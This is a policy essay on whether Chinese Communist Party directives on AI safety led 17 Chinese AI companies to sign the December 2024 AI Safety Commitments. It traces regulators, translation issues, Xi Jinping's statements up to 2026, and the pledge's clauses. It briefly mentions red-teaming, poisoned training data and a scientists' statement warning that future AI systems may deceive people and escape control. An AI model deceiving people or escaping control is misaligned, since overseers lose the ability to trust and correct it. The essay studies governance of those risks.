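# Communist Party Directives on AI Safety and the Safety Promises of Chinese AI Companies

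## Party documents, regulators and industry bodies: the background

Chinese AI safety pledges are voluntary promises by the country's AI developers to look for dangers in their models and guard against them. The main one is the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. Two bodies close to the government organised the commitments. Five months earlier, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party had called for a state system to oversee AI safety, so the obvious explanation is that the companies signed in response.

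The dates complicate that explanation. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from around the world, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments). The party's Central Committee adopted its decision eight weeks later, on 18 July, and the Chinese pledge followed on 24 December. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found some identical wording in the two pledges and saw good reason to think that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, also pointed out that the Chinese organisers work under a government ministry. Both observations seem right, and they suggest different causes for the Chinese pledge.

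### Who issues what

China has separate party and state hierarchies, and the party directs the state. The Central Committee, with roughly 200 full members, is the party's senior assembly. It meets in full sessions called plenums, and the third plenum of each five-year term usually deals with economic reform. Between plenums, the Politburo, a group of about 24 officials, runs the party under General Secretary Xi Jinping. The Politburo formally reports to the Central Committee, but it tends to send texts to the committee rather than receive them. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*, for example, Xi presented the draft of the July 2024 decision to the committee on the Politburo's behalf. A plenum decision is about the closest thing outsiders have to a considered statement of what the top leadership wants.

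The State Council, China's cabinet, supervises the ministries and prepares draft laws for the legislature. In May 2024 it listed an AI law as "under preparation", according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. By March 2025 the legislature was promising only more research on AI legislation.

Two agencies matter most for the pledges. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the technology industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that CAC answers to a party commission and that its head is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. MIIT is under the State Council, where a vice premier oversees it.

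Each agency has technical bodies beneath it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC and writes AI safety standards and frameworks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, researches AI policy, tests models and organises the main company pledges. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry body that MIIT guides and CAICT largely runs. CAICT serves as AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, as the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reported.

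```
Communist Party leadership
(Central Committee; Politburo under Xi Jinping)
|
|-- Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (party)
|     |-- CAC
|           |-- TC260: writes standards
|           |-- AI companies: must register public AI services
|
|-- State Council (cabinet)
      |-- MIIT
            |-- CAICT
                  |-- AIIA
                        |-- AI companies: join and sign by choice
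```

In practice, CAC's and MIIT's responsibilities overlap more than the chart shows, and the Asia Society describes the whole system as "fragmented by design". Both agencies are also involved in AI safety standards. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that MIIT set up a rival committee, with a working group on safety and governance, in December 2024, the same month as the pledge. When the party leadership asks for AI safety oversight without naming an agency, more than one agency can claim the job. That competition might have contributed to the pledge, which came from MIIT's side of the chart, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

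Luong and Arnold (2021) conclude in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that AIIA's activities probably reflect the central government's priorities more than the industry's where the two diverge. Four government bodies, including MIIT and CAC, led the group of institutions that founded AIIA in October 2017. Of its 567 named members, 511 were companies, but state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the vice-chairs. AIIA also steers public money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund.

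If anything, the ties have since grown closer. At AIIA's plenary meeting in February 2026, an MIIT official set out the ministry's priorities for AI, and the chair of AIIA's strategic committee was a former MIIT vice minister, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards. It seems very unlikely that AIIA would launch a national pledge that MIIT opposed. But MIIT has many aims, and industry self-regulation was part of the last of the four priorities the official listed, mentioned after chips, industrial models, open-source software and international cooperation. A pledge can therefore reflect "government priorities" without deriving from a particular sentence from the Central Committee.

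### Which documents bind companies

Chinese officials give these documents very different weight. The table runs from the most politically authoritative to the least.

| Document | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision | Central Committee | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | No; it binds party bodies and officials |
| Five-year plan | The party recommends, the state adopts | Plan for 2026–2030 | Mostly no; it directs government agencies |
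| Study session readout | Official media, on the Politburo's behalf | Session on a "safer China", February 2025 | No; it is a signal to officials |
| Ministry rule | CAC, MIIT and other agencies | Generative AI measures, July 2023 | Yes |
| Technical standard | TC260 and similar committees | Generative AI security assessment document, February 2024 | Only where a rule relies on it |
| Industry pledge | AIIA and CAICT | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | No |

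Political authority runs from the party down through regulators to industry bodies, but legal force is concentrated with the regulators. The CPC Central Committee's July 2024 decision, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), makes party committees at every level responsible for carrying out its plans, calls for a competent department to take charge of each reform, and provides for inspections. These provisions place no duties on companies. A senior official of the legislature told reporters after the plenum that many of the reforms also need new or amended laws before they can take effect. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), which quotes that official, gives 2029 as the deadline for the whole programme.

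The decision is authoritative but vague. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counted about 300 reform measures in 50 pages but only four mentions of AI, and described the text as a list of priorities without specific targets. Concordia AI was sure that officials would implement the AI safety clause but did not know how.

Where to place the study session readout in the table is a judgment call. At a Politburo study session, an outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi speaks. The readout is the official news summary and usually the only public record. China Daily's *习近平:加强国家生物安全风险防控和治理体系建设* (2021), a bilingual readout of a session on biosecurity, follows that order and gives Xi a good deal of space and the discussion very little. Readouts have no legal standing, but an official who ignored Xi's reported words would take a risk, and a ministry rule that contradicted them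 would probably not last.

The state exercises its power over AI companies through ministry rules. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the authorities. Concordia AI counted 238 registrations in 2024 and 302 in total since the rule appeared. Developers must give regulators access to a model before release, and both the provincial and national cyberspace authorities must approve it. The assessment includes test questions on the risks that TC260 listed in February 2024. TC260 cannot compel companies to follow its documents, but a company that fails those questions may be unable to register its chatbot.

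The December 2024 pledge has no such backing. Concordia AI found no binding enforcement in it, though CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and testing by 15 March 2025. So no legal instrument connects the plenum decision to the pledge. If the decision caused the pledge, it did so through people at MIIT, CAICT and AIIA who chose, or felt obliged, to act on it.

### One word for "safety" and "security"

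The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which English speakers tend to use for accidents and harmful systems, and "security", which they tend to use for enemies, crime and threats to the state. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that *anquan* can refer to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, to the cybersecurity of a model, or to keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. For years senior leaders had asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan took them to mean mainly national security and China's own control of the technology.

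The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so the English wording of the Third Plenum decision depends partly on the translator. In the official English text, the party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The same Chinese sentence also uses *anquan* in a clause on computer networks, where the translators wrote "cybersecurity". Elsewhere in the paragraph they wrote "workplace safety" and "food and drug safety", and they translated biological *anquan* as "biosafety and biosecurity", where China Daily had used only "biosecurity" in 2021. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenums Resolution on Reforms* (2024), a quick news summary, translated the AI clause as an "AI security supervision system", which is also defensible.

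Concordia AI pointed out that the official English translation of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), which most analysts call a "decision", uses "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents used "security". The choice was probably deliberate, since a party institute, the Institute of Party History and Literature, did the translation. But the English version is for foreigners, and the officials who must carry out the clause read the Chinese, which could mean either.

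The pledge has the same ambiguity, because its Chinese title also uses *anquan*. When CAICT and its partners published an expanded version in July 2025, they put "Security and Safety" in the English title. The use of *anquan* in both the directive and the pledge is almost no evidence that one produced the other, because a Chinese author writing about AI safety for unrelated reasons would have used the same word.

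### What it would mean for a directive to explain a pledge

A directive explains a pledge if, without the directive, the companies would have made no pledge, made it at a different time, or promised different things. Showing that the directive came before the pledge is not enough, because the Seoul Commitments also came before it.

The plenum decision could have influenced the pledge in two ways. MIIT could have told CAICT to produce a pledge to help carry out the decision. Or CAICT staff could have read the decision, guessed that the ministry would soon want evidence of progress, and started work without an order. The decision invites such initiative, since it calls on party committees to encourage "pioneering efforts". Ministries rarely publish their instructions to think tanks, so the lack of a public order counts only slightly against the first possibility.

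There may be different explanations for why the companies made a pledge, why they made it in December 2024, and why it contains the clauses it does, so it helps to consider each question separately.

AIIA and CAICT had experience with pledges and an interest in AI safety before the plenum decision of July 2024, which suggests that the decision is not the reason the safety pledge exists. Singer notes that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline in 2019 and 2020, and Concordia AI reports that the two bodies launched an AI safety benchmark, a set of tests for models, in April 2024. The directive could still have provided the push to get most of the country's leading developers to sign, after only Zhipu had signed in Seoul.

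Tributes to the party in the organisers' own writing would be only limited evidence that their ideas came from it. CAICT opened its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk from the same month as the pledge, with Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and then said that it drew widely on international experience. Singer argues that Chinese policy ideas need visible Chinese roots to be legitimate. If so, CAICT would have had reason to cite the leadership even for an idea taken from abroad.

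A directive with a 2029 deadline cannot by itself explain why the pledge came in December 2024. If the directive did set the date, there should be an intermediate step, such as a ministry work plan, and other agencies should have responded in the same months. TC260's framework of September 2024 fits that pattern. The most likely alternative is that the pledge was timed for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which was the deadline for the Seoul signatories to act on their promises.

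The pledge's clauses are the hardest part of it to attribute to the directive. The Central Committee's decision devotes half a sentence to AI safety and calls there for government oversight, whereas the pledge is voluntary. The decision contains nothing that could have served as a model for the pledge's clauses on red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) or safeguards for open-source models. If those clauses came from the party, they should closely resemble passages in the longer party and ministry documents that followed the plenum. If they came from abroad, they should resemble the commitments made in Seoul or foreign companies' own policies.

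The Seoul Commitments centre on risk thresholds, which are levels of danger set in advance at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. The Chinese pledge puts much less weight on them. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have seemed too restrictive. If Singer is right, the party's influence shows mainly in what the companies did not promise, and it came more from the leadership's wish for growth than from its call for oversight.

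## What China's leaders have said about AI safety

China's leaders said little about the dangers of AI before July 2024, and they made most of their more specific statements after companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments that December. Those later statements cannot explain why the companies signed, but they give some idea of what the leadership meant by the half-sentence it adopted at the Third Plenum. They could also have influenced later versions of the pledge, such as the one CAICT and its partners published in July 2025.

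### From 2018 to the Third Plenum

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, about a year after the government published a national plan to develop the technology. According to the readout, the leaders wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). They have repeated those three words ever since, so it is hard to tell from the words whether their views have changed. DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy, translated the first word, *anquan*, as "secure" in 2018, according to its editor in *Forum*, the project's 2025 set of expert comments.

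For the next few years, China's top leaders said little about AI safety. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 contained one brief reference to speeding up innovation in AI safety technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In October 2023, Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles for international use, including a call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Sheehan notes that advisers to the science ministry had used similar words in 2021, but Xi's initiative gave them the top leadership's endorsement.

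At a summit in Britain a few weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sheehan did not take this as proof that the leadership was worried, since China had another reason to sign, the fear that other countries would write the rules without it. The same doubt applies to Premier Li Qiang's remarks on AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. All of these statements were addressed to foreigners, and none assigned any task to a Chinese agency.

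In the Third Plenum decision, the leadership addressed its own officials. The CPC Central Committee adopted the decision on 18 July 2024 and released it on 21 July, along with Xi's note explaining it. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, gives the release date as 22 July. Sheehan translates the AI clause literally as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like law than the "oversight systems" of the official English text.

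The clause is in the decision's national security section, in a passage on public security governance that also covers disaster relief. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean politically sensitive content, because the decision deals with generative AI's output in a separate section. His reading seems right, but officials can infer from the placement only roughly how serious the problem is, not which AI accidents to prepare for.

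The party's own explanations would have left an official who read them fairly free to choose which AI risks to work on. One official explainer discussed AI's effects on jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but left out the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to those dangers, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping general-purpose large models under control.

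Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven most senior leaders, also edited study materials on the decision (possibly the source of the explainer that Sheehan describes). In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI researcher Ng says the materials stress "forward looking prevention" and reducing risks as far as possible. They also refer favourably to the EU's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards.

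Those references matter a good deal in explaining the pledge. By July 2024 there had been two safety summits, and the second had produced the Seoul Commitments. A CAICT researcher who looked in the party's study materials for hints on how to carry out the clause would have found approval of foreign safety work. The party might therefore have prompted the Chinese organisers to look abroad, so the directive and the foreign model are not fully separate explanations.

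Some Chinese analysts expected the clause to lead to action. In December 2024, the month of the pledge, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, argued that the plenum had made AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years". The essay, which Concordia AI summarised, listed deepfakes, cyberattacks and unexplainable models among the risks. It also listed the risk of China developing AI more slowly than other countries, which the term *anquan* covers but few Western researchers would call a "safety" risk.

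### Davos and the "safer China" session

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee, spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025, four weeks after the companies signed. He described unchecked global competition in AI as a "grey rhino", a term for a very likely but neglected threat, and promised that China would "not engage in reckless international competition". He also compared safety to the brakes of a car on a motorway, because a driver needs reliable brakes to accelerate with confidence.

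Concordia AI took the speech as a sign of greater concern. Senior officials had rarely called anything a grey rhino, and when they had used the term for financial risks, government action had tended to follow. But Ding applied it to the race between countries, not to AI systems, and a warning about the race fits with China's complaints about US export controls. Ding's comparison of safety to brakes is more informative. He was telling his audience that safety would help China develop AI faster, which companies would be comfortable hearing and which he probably believed.

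The leadership's next statement was for a domestic audience. At a study session on 28 February 2025 about building a "safer China", Xi asked officials to do more about five areas of public safety: disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, cybersecurity and, last, AI. In the same sentence he asked for a shift from "reactive response to proactive prevention", as the readout is translated in *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025) by CSIS, a US think tank.

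The list is close to the one in the Third Plenum decision, so the session mainly confirmed that AI belonged with public security. AI safety was also a small item in a long speech in which Xi put political security first, meaning the protection of party rule and ideology. But three days earlier, a revised National Emergency Response Plan had added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI reasonably read the two texts together as a sign that the plenum's clause was being incorporated into ordinary planning.

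This did not carry over into economic policy. The premier's annual work report in March 2025 covered large models and AI in robots, but not AI safety. However, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, for the first time included a line on "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and use. Concordia AI was not surprised by the premier's omission, because the annual meeting is mostly about growth. Still, an official who took the year's priorities from the work report would have had no reason to act quickly on AI safety.

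### The study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, more than six years after the first. Between the two sessions, ChatGPT appeared and the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that drew worldwide attention. Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about self-reliance, practical applications and "orderly development", which are also named in the rest of its title. Xi wanted better basic research, Chinese chips and software, wider use of AI in industry, and support through taxes, government purchasing and education.

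The fifth of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech is about safety. Xi said AI brings an unprecedented opportunity for development and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked officials to work faster on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also asked them to build systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, and to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

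The request for monitoring, warning and response was the new part of Xi's April remarks, and the most practical. Xi did not explain these disaster-management terms in the readout, but they ordinarily mean watching for signs of danger, alerting the people who can act, and having a plan for when things go wrong. In the Third Plenum decision, the Central Committee had asked for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" against biological threats, and Xi was extending roughly the same approach to AI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing for DigiChina, found similar mechanisms in a 2021 set of AI ethics guidelines and in the February 2025 emergency plan.

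The word "controllable" appears twice in the readout, with different meanings. In the safety paragraph, it appears alongside "safe" and "reliable". In the paragraph on chips and software, Xi asked for systems that are "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), which DigiChina's editor explains means free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. Not every use of "control" is therefore evidence of concern about runaway AI.

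Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck by how closely the readout followed earlier party messages, despite the changes in the technology. The readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Toner added that the choice of lecturer, a specialist in computer vision, also suggested continuity. She acknowledged that the Politburo might know more about recent developments than it wanted to show outsiders.

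Singer concentrated on the risk paragraph, which he called Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He thought the specific measures pointed to regulation soon. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position. They agreed that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that texts of this kind normally give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. But they concluded that Xi had reinforced existing policy without changing its direction. Standards agencies already had detailed work plans, and Wagner and Zhou were unsure that the speech would make the agencies work faster.

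Concordia AI was a little more hopeful in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #20*. It described the reference to monitoring systems as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document, and thought new standards or regulations might come sooner as a result. Other contributors to the DigiChina collection paid much less attention to safety. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote mainly about US technology controls, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, about getting AI into wide use. Their emphasis was a fair summary of the session as a whole, judging by how much space the readout gives each topic.

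Toner and Singer were asking partly different questions. Toner asked whether the leadership had updated its understanding of the technology, and Singer asked whether it had become more worried. Both could be right, because a leader can become more worried about AI without having a view on language models in particular. Singer's prediction of imminent regulation has held up less well than his reading of the tone, and Wagner and Zhou were closer on regulation. The legislature added some AI safety language to the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025, but in March 2026 it was still promising only more "legislative research" on AI, in almost the same words as a year before.

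An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explained why a Politburo study session is unlikely to produce much new policy. Party officials choose the lecturer and work with him on the lecture for months, with as many as three rehearsals. The session itself usually announces views the leader has already settled on. The contributor still found the language on risk surprising and possibly more forward-leaning than anything Xi had said before, but noted that the Third Plenum's call for an oversight system had so far produced almost nothing of substance.

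ChinaTalk also gives an example of how a Politburo study session can reach MIIT, the ministry that oversees CAICT. The Politburo studied blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in 2019, and MIIT quoted Xi's remarks in its blockchain guidance two years later. The companies signed their pledge only five months after the Third Plenum, so if they were responding to its decision, it reached them unusually fast or through informal channels.

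### Loss of control enters Xi's speeches

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", where Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, gave a lecture. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation of the readout, contains only a general request to "guard against related risks" and does not mention loss of control. In July, however, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in a second DigiChina *Forum* that Xi had already raised the alarm about loss of control at the January session. She was commenting on a speech that Xi gave in July.

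Arcesati was right. Xi's full speech appeared in the 11th issue for 2026 of *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, had said it would be published on 1 June. In the CPC Central Committee's published text, Xi tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk such as technology slipping out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He also repeats the April 2025 request for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Both passages are in the last of his five points, on governance, and are missing from the readout.

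Earlier in the speech, available in English as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), Xi listed the industries he had in mind: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. "Technology slipping out of control" could therefore apply to an engineered microbe as easily as to a robot. The speech clearly covered AI, but it would be a stretch to call it a warning about runaway AI.

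The differences between the two versions are a problem for anyone who relies on readouts, including Toner. If the editors cut three named risks and a monitoring system from the January readout, they could have cut a reference to language models from the April 2025 one. The delay between versions also affects the dating of directives, because the public learned in June what Xi had said in January, while Yu, as the session's lecturer, probably knew much earlier. An organisation like CAICT could therefore act on a leader's words before outsiders knew about them.

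The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the national agenda for 2026–2030, came out in March 2026 and refers to AI 30 times. Most of the references concern its use in the economy, but several sections deal with safety, and the plan provides for managing AI risks over a system's whole life. Concordia AI noticed that the call for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" closely matches what Xi had said in April 2025. Xi had spoken of monitoring "technology" where the plan says "safety".

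The new five-year plan covers AI safety in more detail than the previous one. The previous plan did refer to it briefly, so Concordia AI exaggerated slightly when it announced in a heading that AI safety had entered a five-year plan for the first time. The new plan provides for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for better laws and ethics guidelines. It also includes a cautious phrase about "exploring pathways" towards AGI, the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document since a brief one in 2023. The only examples of AI risk that Concordia AI found in the plan were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", all familiar problems by 2026.

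The premier's work report that month called for "improving AI governance", a phrase no earlier work report had used. MIIT's minister told reporters that he wanted to "especially emphasize" safety and that AI must remain under people's control. His wording is close to Xi's from 2023, which shows that MIIT's leadership had adopted the president's line by 2026, but it is not evidence of what the ministry told CAICT in 2024.

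Xi gave his fullest public statement about AI safety on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), has safety as the second of its four points, after innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险), to prevent abuse and malicious use, and to keep AI "always under human control". He again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

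Near the end, Xi separately said that because AI was advancing so quickly, governments had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控). Arcesati considers this Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. He had used the same Chinese word in January about future industries in general, but this sentence is plainly about AI.

Arcesati suggested that by "inherent" risks Xi might have meant flaws in the models themselves, in which case he may be worried that AI systems will behave unpredictably. TC260's September 2024 framework had already used the same Chinese word to distinguish risks within the technology from other risks. But an essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as a matter of preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati thought it unclear whether the leadership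 shares the fear that an AI system might pursue goals of its own.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, put more weight on how prominently Xi discussed risk. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or include it in a catch-all list. Lu noted that Xi had also discussed AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier, and she saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". She attributed the shift to Chinese models having nearly caught up with American ones. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as distant and as someone else's problem. Lu left open whether the shift was sincere and whether action would follow.

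Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected that it would, most likely through more pre-release testing and stricter limits on what companies may release. She also noted that Xi had renewed his support for open-source AI, even though openly released models grow riskier as they become more capable.

Many people in China will have learned of the speech through state media, where the warning was less prominent. The *Global Times* report, Ma and Zhang's *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), opens with international cooperation and includes the call for human control, but omits the phrase about loss of control. The only Chinese technology executive in the report, Xu Li of the AI company SenseTime, said that the speech had "deeply inspired" him and named two of Xi's four points, openness and solidarity, but not safety. One executive's remarks to a newspaper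 are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company can publicly embrace a speech by Xi without addressing the part about risk.

### What the leaders left out

Since April 2025, China's leaders have used almost the same wording on AI safety four times, as the table shows. The lists of risks attached to it are short and have varied.

| Statement | What officials should build | What it covers | Risks named alongside it |
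|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, April 2025 (readout) | Technology monitoring, early risk warning, emergency response | AI | None |
| Study session, January 2026 (full text) | Technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | Future industries, including AI in robots | Technology out of control, breaches of ethics, misuse of data |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Safety monitoring, risk early warning, emergency response | AI | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches |
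| World AI Conference, July 2026 | Laws, technological monitoring, early warning, emergency response | AI, in all countries | Abuse and malicious use; loss of control, later in the speech |

The leaders did not describe a concrete accident in any of these statements. Xi did not discuss models that deceive their users or help someone make a biological weapon, although TC260 had already told developers in February 2024 to pay attention to both. He also did not set a risk threshold or suggest that anyone should. Some of this is normal in statements of this kind, and Concordia AI thinks general language is sensible in a plan that has to last five years. But a company could not have worked out from the leaders' words which tests to run or when to stop.

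The statements also give companies no safety duties of their own. In Chinese, the sentences about monitoring and warning have no grammatical subject, and the English translators supply "we". The context makes it fairly clear that Xi was talking to officials. In February 2025 he addressed party committees and governments at every level, and in January 2026 he ended by telling leading cadres to study science. The statements present companies as innovators. One of Xi's five points in January 2026 was about companies, and in it he asked for more leading technology firms and for state-owned companies to invest in new industries. The five-year plan comes closest to giving companies a safety duty because it includes stronger registration and security assessments, but these build on requirements that regulators had already imposed.

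None of the leaders asked companies to sign a pledge. The closest support for one comes from scholars interpreting the Third Plenum decision. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, recommended that the government lead on AI safety while making full use of "market" and "community" governance, which would allow promises by an industry body. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, but the proposal was their own, and they published it a month after the companies signed.

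## What Chinese AI companies have promised

Chinese companies signed at least four collective pledges on AI between December 2024 and November 2026. The first covered AI safety in general. The other three were about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, often by operating other software. CAICT or AIIA organised three of the four. CAICT also released an expanded version of the first pledge in July 2025, but accounts differ on whether companies signed it.

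### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

AIIA announced the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, but CAICT seems to have written them. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT said it had researched, drafted and released the text through AIIA. If the Third Plenum decision shaped the wording, it most likely did so through CAICT. The companies' main decision was whether to sign, though they may have commented on drafts, since several of them help CAICT with other work (it thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their support with the 2026 report).

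The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with a list of the first 17 signatories. Six belong to large technology groups: Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that build large language models. iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm are older AI companies. The other three are the security company 360 and two state-owned telecoms businesses, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The party appoints the top managers of China's big state-owned groups, so for the two telecoms businesses a voluntary pledge may differ little from an instruction.

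Moonshot AI is the most notable company missing from the list. A month after the announcement, Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as a Chinese developer whose reasoning model could compete with OpenAI's o1. StepFun and Baichuan, two other start-ups that train large models, are also missing. The three companies may have declined, or AIIA may not have asked them. Moonshot kept releasing leading models, so signing was not a condition of doing business in China. Its absence is weak evidence against the idea that the leadership ordered the industry to sign, because an order would probably have reached such a prominent company.

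Lack of interest in safety doesn't seem to explain every absence. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus, a July 2025 statement in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines on AI behaviour. The statement warns that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, which is much stronger than anything in the AIIA text.

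The 17 companies made promises in six areas:

1. Safety teams: put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, set risk baselines, take suitable precautions with open-source releases, and manage risks throughout development and use.
2. Testing: have experts red-team models before each release or update, and check how reliably large models reason and perform in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
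3. Data security: detect and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, and stop models from leaking private information.
4. Infrastructure security: monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them for weaknesses, and prepare an emergency response.
5. Transparency: publish safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it carries.
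6. Frontier research: study the risks of new applications such as agents and AI-controlled robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

Companies have a lot of freedom in how they carry out these promises. Each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines and can use its own staff as red-teamers. The text contains no deadlines, penalties or minimum level of safety. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but AIIA did not specify who the stakeholders are or what they may inspect. Some of the promises probably required little new work from companies whose chatbots had already passed the regulators' safety assessment.

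CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking the companies for details by March 2025, including the datasets they use for safety evaluations. Concordia AI reported that CAICT also encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the two American companies' own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious, and called the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken.

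The December 2024 pledge cites no party document and does not name the Seoul Commitments. CAICT knew of the Third Plenum decision and the commitments, both possible sources for the pledge. Its risk report of the same month quoted the decision's call for an AI safety oversight system and described the commitments, including the promise to pause development when the risks are too great.

In the risk report, CAICT also gives its own reasons for industry self-regulation. It argues that laws take a long time to write and tend to fall behind the technology, that AI products cross borders and so are hard for any one government to control, and that the supply chain involves so many parties that somebody has to coordinate them. None of these reasons depends on a party instruction, but CAICT is a think tank under a ministry and might well have given similar reasons for something the ministry already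 wanted.

### The disputed second round

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and its partners released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. This time the convener was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another government think tank, according to CAICT's announcement.

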